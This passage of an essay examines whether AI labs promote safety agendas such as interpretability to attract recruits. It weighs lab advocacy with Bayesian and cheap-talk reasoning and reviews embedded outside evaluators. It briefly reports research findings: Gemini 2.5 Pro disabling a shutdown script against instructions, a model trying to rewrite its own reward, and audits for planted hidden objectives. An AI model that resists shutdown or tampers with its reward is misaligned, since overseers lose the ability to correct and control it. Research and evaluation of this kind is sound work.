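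Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their whole database, which covers eleven institutions over more than five years. Anthropic was recruiting for many more than four jobs in the same general area. Companies may therefore be putting more effort into harms that arise after a model's release than their papers suggest, but outsiders can't judge how well that work is going if nobody publishes it.

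Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote an essay about interpretability, which had three titles on the page, even though safeguards had more vacancies. This counts against the simplest version of the hiring explanation, in which a lab praises whatever work it needs people for. It fits better with the idea that an attractive agenda makes the company more appealing in general, and that some of the people it attracts go to work on something else. When Amodei described interpretability as a draw, he did not limit the remark to people who joined that team.

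The evidence on the other labs is thinner. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a personal newsletter whose author had an AI model sort the vacancies, gives the same number of interpretability roles at Anthropic and only seven research postings of any kind at OpenAI. OpenAI's alignment team was not publicly recruiting at the time. The author suggests that the teams might have been full, or that OpenAI might have been hiring privately or become more interested in products than research. OpenAI has also advertised for researchers in misalignment and robustness (*Researcher, Misalignment Research* and *Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training*). These titles show that the company works on these topics, but not how many people work on them.

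### Research that stays inside the labs

A lab's papers can be a poor guide to its priorities because it has good reasons to publish a larger share of its work on some topics than on others. Results on robustness can help people attack a model, while results on interpretability are relatively safe to share. Suppose a lab completes 20 projects on each and publishes 15 on interpretability and 5 on robustness. Someone counting the papers would think that it cared three times as much about interpretability.

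Delaney and colleagues recognised this problem and looked at incentives partly to compensate for it. But incentives also affect what a company chooses to publish. In the example, the lab might have held back its robustness results to protect its models, or published its interpretability results to impress recruits. In the second case, the count would reflect a hiring incentive that affected what the lab published but not which research it did.

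In its advertisement for a misalignment researcher, OpenAI asks for "influential internal or external papers", so some of the team's best work may never reach outsiders. Publication policies also change. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's output of generative AI papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. They cite reporting that the company may have been holding back research for competitive reasons, and think its growing responsibility for Gemini probably contributed. A fall in Google DeepMind's papers on a safety topic during those years would therefore not show that its researchers had lost interest.

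Some published work is missing from the counts too. Delaney and colleagues counted a paper with an outsider as first author only if the company's website linked to it. This could exclude many of the 25 or so papers that outsiders wrote in a year under Google DeepMind's mentors. That is a large number compared with the 80 papers counted from three labs over two and a half years. A count based on citations can instead miss work that a lab publishes itself. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database built largely by following citations. It at first missed two papers from the site where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, because hardly anyone had cited the versions posted elsewhere.

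The choice of categories matters most for the smallest topics. Delaney and colleagues classified one paper, about a model that tried to rewrite its own reward, as power-seeking research, though they noted that it overlapped with model organisms. Moving it would have doubled the count for model organisms, one of the topics they described as neglected.

Counting also gives a minor update the same weight as a major discovery. Stein-Perlman called the method crude, and tried to improve on it in *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*. He planned to have safety researchers score each paper so he could compare the quality of the labs' work. He gave up, largely because he expected it to be hard to find people willing to score the papers.

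## Other explanations for the same pattern

A lab that needs recruits has a reason to praise research that attracts them. But a lab whose staff were enthusiastic about that research would praise it too, and so might one that wanted to reassure a regulator or improve its products. Several of these explanations can be true of the same lab, though they lead to different expectations about timing, spending and bad news.

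If hiring is the main reason for a lab's advocacy, the lab should promote an agenda most when it needs people and lose interest when it has enough. It would have little reason to publish results that make the agenda look worse. It might also neglect the work once recruits arrived, as long as future recruits did not find out.

### When a lab hires less

Frontier labs have not stopped recruiting for long enough to show clearly whether hiring needs shape the research they promote. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (June 2026) described companies placing extraordinary value on the very few people who know how to direct AI research, even as they race to automate it. One or two important hires can attract others, so a lab may want to look appealing even when it has few vacancies.

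Google DeepMind provides the nearest thing to a test of whether hiring needs explain the pattern. In early December 2025 it was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI, according to Wiblin's summary of his interview with Rohin Shah. That same week, Neel Nanda's group published its long call for other researchers to adopt pragmatic interpretability. If the group had mainly wanted applicants, it would have had less reason to publish the call then.

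But a lab also has to keep its staff. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026) reports that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. The 2025 ratios were 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. These ratios all cover far more than safety staff, but they suggest that keeping people had become a bigger problem for DeepMind while its hiring was relatively slow.

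Anthropic's timing fits the hiring explanation better. *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that the company's interpretability team hired 10 people during 2023, had 17 members by April 2024 and expected to keep growing into 2025. In those months Anthropic was telling engineers that superposition had become mainly an engineering problem. It had dropped the claim by June 2025. But the team may still have been hiring quickly then, and may have changed its mind because of what it had learned.

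### Belief and founders' interests

We would expect people who sincerely believe in an agenda to pursue it even when it doesn't help their employer, as Jan Leike did in his dispute with OpenAI over compute. We would also expect them to be willing to help competitors. Farquhar and Shah encourage their colleagues at Google DeepMind to advise outside researchers, and say they are happy that many of these people now work at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute. A recruiter would count most of them as losses, although ambitious readers can also learn from the remark that knowing the team can lead to a good job.

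Researchers' sincere belief in an agenda does not rule out a hiring motive, because the executives who control the compute may value the agenda mainly for attracting those researchers, who may not know this.

If founders' interests determine which research a lab promotes, labs that compete for the same recruits should still favour different agendas. Anthropic's large share of the interpretability papers fits this explanation, but a founder's influence can fade. Delaney and colleagues left companies' values out of their analysis partly because they thought labs might become more driven by profit as the financial stakes grew.

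### The charge of safety-washing

Some critics think labs present work as safety research mainly to improve their reputations, which they call safety-washing. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024), Remmelt Ellen argued that looking serious about safety helps labs with politicians and customers, and also helps them recruit idealistic people to make AI more capable rather than safer.

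Hiring and reputation are different motives for publicity, and they call for different audiences. A lab concerned with its general reputation should aim its publicity at journalists, officials and customers, while one that wants to hire researchers should aim at people who can judge a technical paper.

On 5 May 2024 the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper listed ten things that Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders might do, with a probability for each. Anthropic published the paper, on Claude 3 Sonnet, later that month. In *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May*, Casper (2024) called the experiments brilliant but thought the paper had done only three of the ten. He was beginning to suspect that safety-washing explained Anthropic's approach to interpretability better than practical safety work did.

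Casper gave the paper 1 − p points for each thing it did and −p points for each thing it did not do, where p was the probability he had assigned. The total is therefore

score = number of things done − sum of the probabilities

He had expected 3.74 of the ten and counted 3, which gave a score of −0.74. The shortfall was small, and everything he had considered more likely than not happened. His charge depends more on which things were missing. Anthropic had presented striking examples, but it had not shown that sparse autoencoders could beat existing methods at a practical task, such as finding and removing a harmful behaviour.

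Casper also objected to the publicity, which included posts by Anthropic's staff and a New York Times article that appeared alongside the paper. He thought earlier publicity like this had encouraged a policy memo's false claim that researchers had already solved interpretability. Readers replied that the investment firm a16z was to blame, since Anthropic's researchers had been clear about how much remained to be done. Casper agreed this was basically fair, but still thought confident statements in the papers had contributed to the misunderstanding.

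One reader defended the eye-catching results because they build excitement for interpretability research. The reader came close to admitting that promotion was part of the purpose, although excitement about a field helps everyone who works in it. The reader would have been more inclined to agree with Casper if Anthropic had made no significant progress in testing its approach over the following year.

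Anthropic did publish a practical test in that time, in which teams looked for a flaw that researchers had planted in a model. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) reports that three of the four teams found it without being told what to look for. They used attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of its training data as well as sparse autoencoders, so the exercise did not settle whether autoencoders were better than simpler tools. Still, a company that only wanted good publicity would have had little reason to run a blind test that its methods could fail.

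Casper accused Anthropic of trying to score points on social media, in the news and with governments, but he did not mention recruits. If he was right, concern for its reputation would explain the company's advocacy better than its hiring needs would.

### DeepMind's founders in 2010

In Google DeepMind's hiring post of February 2025, Shah responded to the charge of safety-washing by writing that the theory "fails to retrodict the history of DeepMind", meaning that it would lead people to guess the company's past wrongly. DeepMind's founders were interested in AGI safety when they started the company in 2010. At that time hardly anyone outside two small organisations worked on the subject, and being openly associated with it hurt people's prospects.

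This is a good argument about why the founders first took an interest in AGI safety, since few recruits cared about it in 2010 and the wish to attract them can hardly have been the reason. It is a much weaker argument about why the company funds safety research now. Suppose that the founders' convictions alone would support a safety team of 10, and that Google pays for another 40 people because the team impresses recruits and regulators. Four fifths of the team would then depend on that appeal, even if the founders were as sincere as Shah says. Google has also owned DeepMind since 2014, so the founders do not have the final say over its budget.

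As more recent evidence, Shah also said that DeepMind has had an AGI safety team since 2016 and has let it grow. He was unsure whether the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had spent more on technical AGI safety than Google had on this team. His comparison was rough, since he had only skimmed a list of grants. He left out the two largest in AI, worth $85 million together, because he did not consider them technical safety research.

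In his interview with Wiblin, Shah described this spending as money that DeepMind "didn't really need to spend". That is true if the team brings the company nothing except safety. If the team also attracts staff or reassures governments, the company gains from that too, and it is unclear from the spending which benefit DeepMind was paying for.

The hiring post also mentions Google's Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for dealing with dangerous abilities in its models. Google published the first version before AI companies made safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Shah said that the safety team had to consult many people outside DeepMind, who would have ignored the team if the company did not take the subject seriously. Those people might equally have agreed because they expected regulation.

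He conceded that not everyone at Google takes AGI safety seriously and that urgent business can push it aside. The argument about 2010 appeared in a job advertisement, so it was meant to reassure applicants who had doubts, but that does not make it wrong.

### Regulators, products and other people's research

Regulation could give a lab a reason to promote safety tests in particular. Delaney and colleagues thought that companies might prefer to develop these tests themselves so they could influence what regulators required. This could be harmless if a company only wanted tests that fitted its usual way of working, but it could also lead to tests that look rigorous and are easy to pass. A lab that wants to hire safety researchers should instead favor demanding tests, since those researchers would rather not join a lab known for easy ones. If a lab's tests became less demanding as a new law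 approached, regulation would be the better explanation.

If labs choose research for its usefulness to products, they should fund whatever makes their models better, even if recruits find the work dull. Shah told Wiblin that his team increasingly needed people who wanted to do "the obvious thing and land it", and fewer who wanted to write "a cool research paper". Many researchers would prefer to write the paper, so Google DeepMind does not seem to have chosen this work to please them. But making Gemini safer does not necessarily make it more profitable. Shah said that a change meant to improve safety could unexpectedly affect how well the model meets other requirements, such as following instructions or speaking many languages.

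A company can also benefit when outsiders build on its research. *Bread Upon the Waters* (Shvadron, 2025) examines scientific papers published by publicly traded American firms between 1990 and 2012. The firms' own patents directly cited only 7 per cent of these papers. For another 33 per cent, outsiders built on the paper and the firm's patents cited that later research.

A very promising discovery would attract both outsiders and more of the firm's own money, so these figures do not show that the outside research helped the firm. To isolate the effect of follow-on research, Shvadron used chance differences in how much attention papers received. Journals group papers into issues more or less at random, and before most people read journals online, an issue with a famous author in it got more attention. Two equally good papers could therefore receive different amounts of follow-on research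 because only one shared an issue with a famous author. Shvadron found that follow-on research led firms to invest more in science, produce better patents and keep more of their researchers.

AI labs differ from these firms in many ways, and they release most of their papers online. But the study suggests a reason a lab might promote an agenda to people it will never employ. That reason would explain, at least as well as hiring does, Anthropic's list of research it wanted others to do and Google DeepMind's free release of sparse autoencoders.

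The finding about retention is surprising, because a scientist with a famous paper should find it easier to leave. Shvadron suggests that firms tried harder to keep scientists whose work outsiders had found valuable, and that those scientists became more productive as others built on their ideas. A lab could therefore publicise an agenda to get useful research from universities and, as a side effect, keep more of its staff.

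### Why interpretability is popular

Members of AI safety forums have argued about whether commercial interests explain the popularity of interpretability. One post compared the field with the American space programme, which received 4.4 per cent of the federal budget at its peak. Landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city, so the government had a military reason to fund what scientists could regard as exploration. On this view, labs favour interpretability because understanding a model's inner workings helps people make it more capable, while the researchers believe they are working purely on safety. The post cited Hyena, a design for more efficient language models whose creators had made some use of interpretability benchmarks.

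One commenter replied that, as far as they knew, nobody had used interpretability to make a major advance in capabilities that would not have happened anyway. The commenter thought researchers chose interpretability because they could define a small problem, make progress and soon find out whether they were right. Many other alignment problems lack these advantages and are miserable to work on. The commenter thought too many people were choosing problems for these reasons, but saw no need to blame commercial pressure.

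If the capabilities explanation is right, a lab should fund interpretability more generously as it becomes more useful, and keep the most useful results to itself. Anthropic has published much of its work, which counts against this explanation, although outsiders cannot know what it has held back. Amodei expected interpretability to give the company a commercial advantage, but he was thinking of customers who need explanations for decisions. Some engineers also doubt that understanding models is a good way to improve them. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes the view that, for now, gathering evidence by trying things takes fewer resources than stopping to look for deeper theories.

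The commenter's explanation predicts that people will choose interpretability even where no lab is directing them. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) gives figures that support this. At ARENA, an advanced training course, 14 of the 16 research projects in June 2023 were on interpretability or close to it. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons attracted about three times as many people as its other hackathons. The essay's author took up interpretability because he wanted to use his background in mathematics and machine learning. The labs' papers or the prospect of a job may still have influenced these students.

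Another forum member thought the jobs mattered a good deal, since interpretability work teaches skills that any AI company will pay for. He suspected that labs liked to train people in it partly because some would later work on capabilities. Others doubted that labs intended this, but found it plausible that students did.

The 2023 essay calls interpretability a "honeypot" that is very good at attracting technical people to AI safety, most of whom would do more good working on something else. If so, its popularity with newcomers gives labs a reason to talk about it, and the commenter's and the hiring explanations are both partly right. But labs would not have needed to create the interest. In April 2024 Anthropic's team estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability worldwide, including its own 17. With so many students interested in the subject,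 the company probably had enough applicants, although it may have been short of experienced ones.

### Quick feedback and useful feedback

If researchers favour an agenda because they can see whether it is working, they can be expected to drop it when it is not, even if it still attracts recruits. Nanda's group did this with sparse autoencoders, but only after months of improving a measurement from which it learned little. Quick feedback can keep people working on a poor idea if they are measuring the wrong thing.

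*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends practical questions instead, and gives an example that needed no special tools. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned it that it would be shut down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after they had told it to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. They read its chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused because it could not both obey the instruction and finish the problems. When they told it that shutting down took priority over everything else, it always complied.

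*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that practical tests have a bias of their own. Interpretability methods require more resources than simple ones but have to beat them at the same task, so the research that survives is whatever improved the score, which may not be what helped anyone understand how models work. A lab could come to favour such research, and recommend it to everyone else, without considering recruitment.

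### How the cases compare

The table sets the hiring explanation beside its strongest rival in each case.

| Case | Direct evidence of a hiring motive | Resources delivered | Claims later revised | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's openness, 2015–16 | Strong: Sutskever's private email | Not applicable to a publishing policy | Yes, as the founders had privately expected | Belief that widely shared AI would be safer |
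| OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023–24 | Limited: Leike later called it an effective retention tool | Reportedly 1–2% of compute, after a pledge of 20% of what OpenAI had in 2023 | OpenAI closed the team within a year but kept its central idea | Its leaders' sincere belief in the agenda |
| Anthropic's interpretability work, since 2021 | Limited: Amodei said it often attracted recruits | A lasting team that grew to 17 people by April 2024 | Yes, gradually | Founders' interest before the company existed |
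| Google DeepMind's change of course, since 2025 | Limited: the team says it describes its approach partly to select candidates | Enough compute, by the team's own account | Yes, within weeks of a general hiring post | Disappointing experimental results |

In each case, the people promoting the idea seem to have believed much of what they said, and the idea also helped their company attract, choose or keep staff. Only Sutskever's email shows someone giving recruitment as a reason while the policy was in force, and that policy was about publishing. For the three cases about alignment research, the evidence shows that the agenda was useful for hiring, but not that anyone chose it for that purpose.

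The labs differed most in what they gave researchers after they joined. Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept paying for interpretability for years, which they did not need to do if they only wanted to announce it. OpenAI gained staff loyalty by promising compute that it mostly did not provide. Leike and Sutskever's belief in the agenda cannot explain the broken promise, since they wanted the compute. OpenAI may have made the promise to recruit and keep staff, but it may also have wanted to look responsible more generally, or its executives may have made the promise sincerely and abandoned it when the chips became valuable for other work.

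Anthropic and Google DeepMind both moved away from trying to understand models completely, but DeepMind told applicants sooner, perhaps because it had less to lose. Anthropic was the lab best known for interpretability, and in April 2024 it had about a third of the world's jobs in the field. A lab in that position would be slow to revise its claims whether it feared losing recruits or its researchers still hoped the original plan would work.

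## How far to discount a lab's advocacy

Readers can rarely establish why a lab recommends an agenda, but they can still estimate how much the recommendation should move them. That depends on how much more likely the lab was to make it if the agenda deserves support than if it doesn't. Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, turns this comparison into a change of belief:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

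The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Prior odds are the reader's odds before seeing the lab's recommendation, and posterior odds are the odds after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the lab would make the recommendation if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would make the recommendation if the claim were false.

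### The same praise from a lab and an outsider

Suppose a student thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an agenda deserves more researchers, so the prior odds are 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. Suppose also that a lab working on the agenda would recommend it with probability 0.9 if it deserved more researchers and 0.6 if it didn't, because the praise would still attract applicants and the staff would still like the work. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, so the lab's recommendation should raise the student's odds to about 0.64, or a 39 per cent chance.

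An outside expert with nothing to gain might be just as likely to recommend a good agenda, but would have only a 0.2 probability of recommending a poor one. The same recommendation from this expert should raise the student's confidence that the agenda is good to 66 per cent. The table gives these two cases and two others, all with invented probabilities.

| Who recommends the agenda | Probability if it deserves more researchers | Probability if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Student's belief afterwards |
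|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lab that is hiring for it | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 39% |
| A disinterested expert | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 66% |
| A lab that praises all its own work | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 30% |
| A disinterested person who knows little about it | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 34% |

If a lab would have been equally likely to praise the agenda whether or not it was good, its praise is no evidence of quality, and the student should stay at 30 per cent. The student doesn't have to decide whether anyone is lying, because staff who sincerely love every project they start would praise a bad one too.

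A lab's silence can be more informative than its praise. The hiring lab in the table has a 0.1 probability of not recommending a good agenda and a 0.4 probability of not recommending a poor one. If it says nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.25, and the student's belief that the agenda is good should fall from 30 per cent to about 10. The student can draw this inference only if they had reason to expect a recommendation. Anthropic went silent in this way when it removed its claim that superposition had become mainly an engineering problem, but an applicant would have needed the old advertisement to notice.

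Endorsements from five employees of the same lab are weaker evidence than five independent endorsements. Colleagues see the same results, hear the same talks and often joined because they already liked the agenda. If the student treated the five as independent and multiplied the odds by 1.5 for each, the probability that the agenda is good would rise to 76 per cent. But once one employee has endorsed the agenda, a second might do so with probability 0.95 if it is good and 0.9 if it is not. The second endorsement should then raise the student's estimate only from 39 to 40 per cent. Former colleagues who have moved to a university or another lab are somewhat more independent, but not by much if they formed their opinions at the first lab.

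Nobody can measure these probabilities properly, because there are few frontier labs and they have promoted few agendas long enough to judge the results. A reader can still ask roughly what the lab would have written if the agenda were unlikely to succeed.

### Two models of interested speakers

Economists have worked out what readers can learn from someone who knows more than they do and wants something from them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) covers the case where the sender loses nothing by sending a message and nobody can check it.

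An invented example shows how their model works. Suppose an agenda's promise is a number from 0 to 100. The lab knows the number, but readers think every value is equally likely. Readers want to give the agenda an amount of effort equal to its promise, while the lab wants them to give it 10 points more. If readers believed whatever number the lab announced, a lab with an agenda worth 40 would announce 50. Readers who expected this would subtract 10, so the lab would announce 60, and before long readers would learn nothing from the numbers.

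Vaguer messages can still be credible. Suppose the lab calls agendas worth less than 30 "weak" and the rest "promising". Readers respond to "weak" with 15 points of effort and to "promising" with 65, the averages of the two ranges. A lab with an agenda worth exactly 30 wants 40 points of effort, which is equally far from both responses, so it has no preference between the words. With a worse agenda it prefers "weak", and with a better one it prefers "promising", so it has no reason to lie. But readers can't distinguish an agenda worth 35 from one worth 95, because the lab calls both "promising".

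If the lab wanted only 5 extra points, it could credibly use three grades instead of two. If it wanted 25 or more, readers could learn nothing from its grades. Crawford and Sobel proved that communication takes this coarse form under fairly general conditions and that, with some further assumptions, it can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected errors in part of the proof, but the theorem stands.

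The model assumes that readers know how far the lab's interests differ from their own. Applicants don't know whether a lab's need for staff leads it to exaggerate by 5 points or 25, and if they guess too low, they will be misled as well as poorly informed. Real labs also publish repeatedly and have reputations to protect, which should make them more careful than the lab in the example. Still, a reader would be unwise to treat Anthropic's phrase "most excited about" as a precise rating of a research direction.

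Readers can do much better with facts they can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the economist Navin Kartik, contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose everyone knows that a lab ran ten tests of a method, and the lab can either publish the number it passed or say nothing. If only a lab with a perfect score published, silence would mean 4.5 passes on average, so a lab with five or more would do better to publish too. Silence would then mean four or fewer, with an average of two, so labs with three or four would also publish. By the same reasoning, every lab with at least one pass would publish, so sceptical readers can treat silence as a score of zero.

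Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied when this kind of scepticism is enough. Readers need to know what the speaker has information about and which conclusion the speaker wants them to reach. Less sophisticated readers can sometimes rely on competition between speakers instead, if several of them have the facts and their interests are sufficiently opposed.

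Frontier labs don't meet these conditions well. Outsiders usually don't know how many experiments a lab ran, so they can't notice that six are missing. A lab may also have a good reason for withholding a result, such as keeping people from using it to attack a model. Competition helps when a rival publishes disappointing findings, as Google DeepMind did with sparse autoencoders, but rival labs have often promoted the same agendas to the same recruits.

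### Industry sponsorship in medicine

Medical researchers have measured the effect of a sponsor's interest much more thoroughly than anyone has in AI. Clinical trials in the same area are fairly alike and usually declare who paid for them, so researchers can compare large numbers of sponsored and unsponsored trials. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that a 2017 systematic review for the Cochrane Collaboration combined 75 of these comparisons, covering more than 8,000 trials.

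In their review, Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices were 27 per cent more likely than other studies to report favourable results on whether the product worked, and 34 per cent more likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. If 50 of every 100 other studies were favourable on each measure, about 64 of every 100 industry-sponsored studies would have favourable results and 67 would have favourable conclusions.

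The gap between those two figures is small, but researchers running a trial have more freedom in interpreting a number than in reporting it. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, a study of reviews about artificially sweetened drinks, cites earlier evidence that results and conclusions agree less often in industry-sponsored work.

The effect of sponsorship on results varies in size. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of papers on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice, in which the odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher if the drink's manufacturer had paid. If half of the independent papers were favourable, odds four times higher would mean that 80 per cent of the sponsored ones were. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials,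 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of the trials with only industry funding and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding.

Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored drug studies produce favourable results 27 per cent more often than unsponsored ones. We can't use this figure to discount what AI labs write, because even in medicine it is not a likelihood ratio, which compares how often a source favours good drugs with how often it favours bad ones. Suppose independent studies favour 60 of 100 drugs that work and 20 of 100 that don't, a ratio of 3. With 27 per cent more favourable results, sponsored studies would favour about 102 drugs instead of 80. If the increase is proportional in both groups, they favour about 76 good drugs and 25 bad ones, so the ratio is still 3 and no discount is needed. If all the extra favourable results are for bad drugs, the numbers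 are 60 and 42, so the ratio falls to about 1.4 and a large discount is needed.

AI also has no equivalent of the drug trials. Essays recommending interpretability don't report a standard outcome that researchers could compare across hundreds of them, and many of the people outside the labs who could write a comparable essay have worked at a lab or hope to. Labs could be less biased than drug companies, because a drug company earns money when doctors believe in its drug, while a lab has to pay the people it persuades to join a failing agenda. But labs often make forecasts, which are easier to inflate than trial results. The medical evidence makes it reasonable to expect some bias, but we can't use it to estimate how much.

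### Reading a recommendation

A claim deserves more weight when it would be hard to fake or would hurt the lab if it proved false, so a reported result should usually count for more than a forecast. Neel Nanda could repeat Anthropic's experiment on readable features, but he could not test the company's claim that the remaining problem was mainly engineering. A forecast deserves more weight if it includes a date and a measurable outcome, because people can later hold the lab to it, but this is little help to someone choosing a thesis topic before that date.

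Chips that a team has received are better evidence that a lab's executives value its research agenda than chips the lab has promised. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) offers some theoretical support, modelling people who can communicate both through talk that carries no direct penalty for misreporting and through a channel that does. Suppose a lab whose executives value an agenda would promise it compute with probability 0.8 and deliver the compute with probability 0.6, while a lab whose executives don't value it would do so with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1. A reader who initially thought it 50 per cent likely that the executives valued the agenda should move to 57 per cent on hearing the promise and to 86 per cent on learning that the team had the chips. OpenAI's Superalignment recruits had only the promise. Even delivered chips are evidence only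 of what the executives believe, and they could be wrong about the science.

Admissions are usually more credible than self-praise, although a lab may admit a small fault to make its larger claims more believable. Admitting that "our experiments take months to approve" is more useful than admitting that "we sometimes work too hard," because only the first might change someone's decision.

Readers should also check whether a claim concerns the lab's own team or the whole field. A lab that says it needs engineers is probably right, because it has little reason to pay people it doesn't need. But that doesn't mean interpretability teams everywhere are short of engineers, or that a university student should become one. Similarly, Google DeepMind's rule for choosing projects is not a good guide for someone with only one chip.

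Farquhar and Shah write in their July 2026 hiring post that the team has "significant leadership support". This is an easy claim to make, and an applicant would struggle to verify it. OpenAI could have written the same in July 2023. An applicant could ask at interview how much compute the team used in the last quarter and which of its requests management turned down.

Farquhar and Shah also say that Google's actions generally influence policy more than those of other labs, because Google has a reputation for seriousness. They may be right, but people at other labs could say something equally flattering about their own employers, so readers should give the claim little weight. Farquhar and Shah concede the same problem when they praise their team's culture, acknowledging that "everyone says this."

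Their claim that much of the team's work might not have happened without them is more useful because it is partly about the field, so an applicant can look for outsiders working on the same questions. The claim is weak if several groups have published similar work. If none has, the reason could be that the questions are unimportant, which the applicant would have to check separately.

Farquhar and Shah write that, for projects that gain little from being inside a frontier lab, "it can just be better to do them externally". This is their most credible sentence because it gives some readers a reason not to apply, and it would be odd to invent it in order to recruit them. It is also the most useful sentence to a student, though it appears in a paragraph about staff's freedom to advise outsiders and does not specify which projects are better done elsewhere.

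### What independent evaluators can see

Readers would have to guess less if someone independent could look inside the labs. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun an arrangement with METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in certain sensitive categories, and it decides what falls into those categories.

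METR's 5 November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows both the value and the limits of access. Anthropic had described the speed-up in a public report in August as significant but smaller than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below two and called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told the public more. The public wording was arguably accurate, but only someone who had read the private version could see how much uncertainty it left out.

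Readers still had to take much of METR's report on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) said that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose the removal and describe where it mattered. Redaction had been a much smaller problem earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted.

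OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and divided it among four organisations. One of them, Transluce, published unusually clear terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models and to some of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, which it says is "not comparable" to an employee's access. Transluce controls its own report and accepts no payment, but OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

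Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the systems that control them. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

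METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will use interpretability to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. In any case, Goodfire would be a poor judge of whether interpretability deserves more researchers, since it has its own interpretability platform.

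None of these assessments covers research priorities. The evaluators examine the safety of models and safeguards, not whether a lab is right to tell students that an agenda is promising, or whether its executives privately rate the agenda as highly as the lab does in its essays. OpenAI also had a large influence on what the evaluators examined. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI published the four areas it wanted outsiders to examine two months before it announced the assessors.

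Amodei's original proposal was broader, asking evaluators to verify that companies kept their "commitments", which could include a pledge of compute to a safety team. An evaluator inside OpenAI in early 2024 could have compared the compute the Superalignment team received with the fifth it was promised, and published the result as a percentage. But Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to share publicly, so even an evaluator who knew the figure might have to leave it out of a public report.

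Evaluators may also share the labs' assumptions. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent enough to be one, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. METR works at Constellation, a Berkeley centre that also hosts some lab employees. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, as its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains, but companies supply the access it needs.

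Gyges's objection has some force, but METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise it. Social ties would matter more if METR judged research agendas. People who meet at the same centre are likely to have heard the same arguments for interpretability, and readers would have to allow for that when assigning a likelihood ratio to METR's endorsement.

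### The cost of discounting too much

A reader who distrusts advocacy can easily discount it too much. In the first table, the hiring lab moves the student's estimate to 39 per cent, while a disinterested person who knows little about the agenda moves it only to 34. The lab has a motive to exaggerate, but it has also seen the experiments, sometimes before outsiders can read about them. The student would do better to listen to the lab than to an outsider, unless the outsider is well informed.

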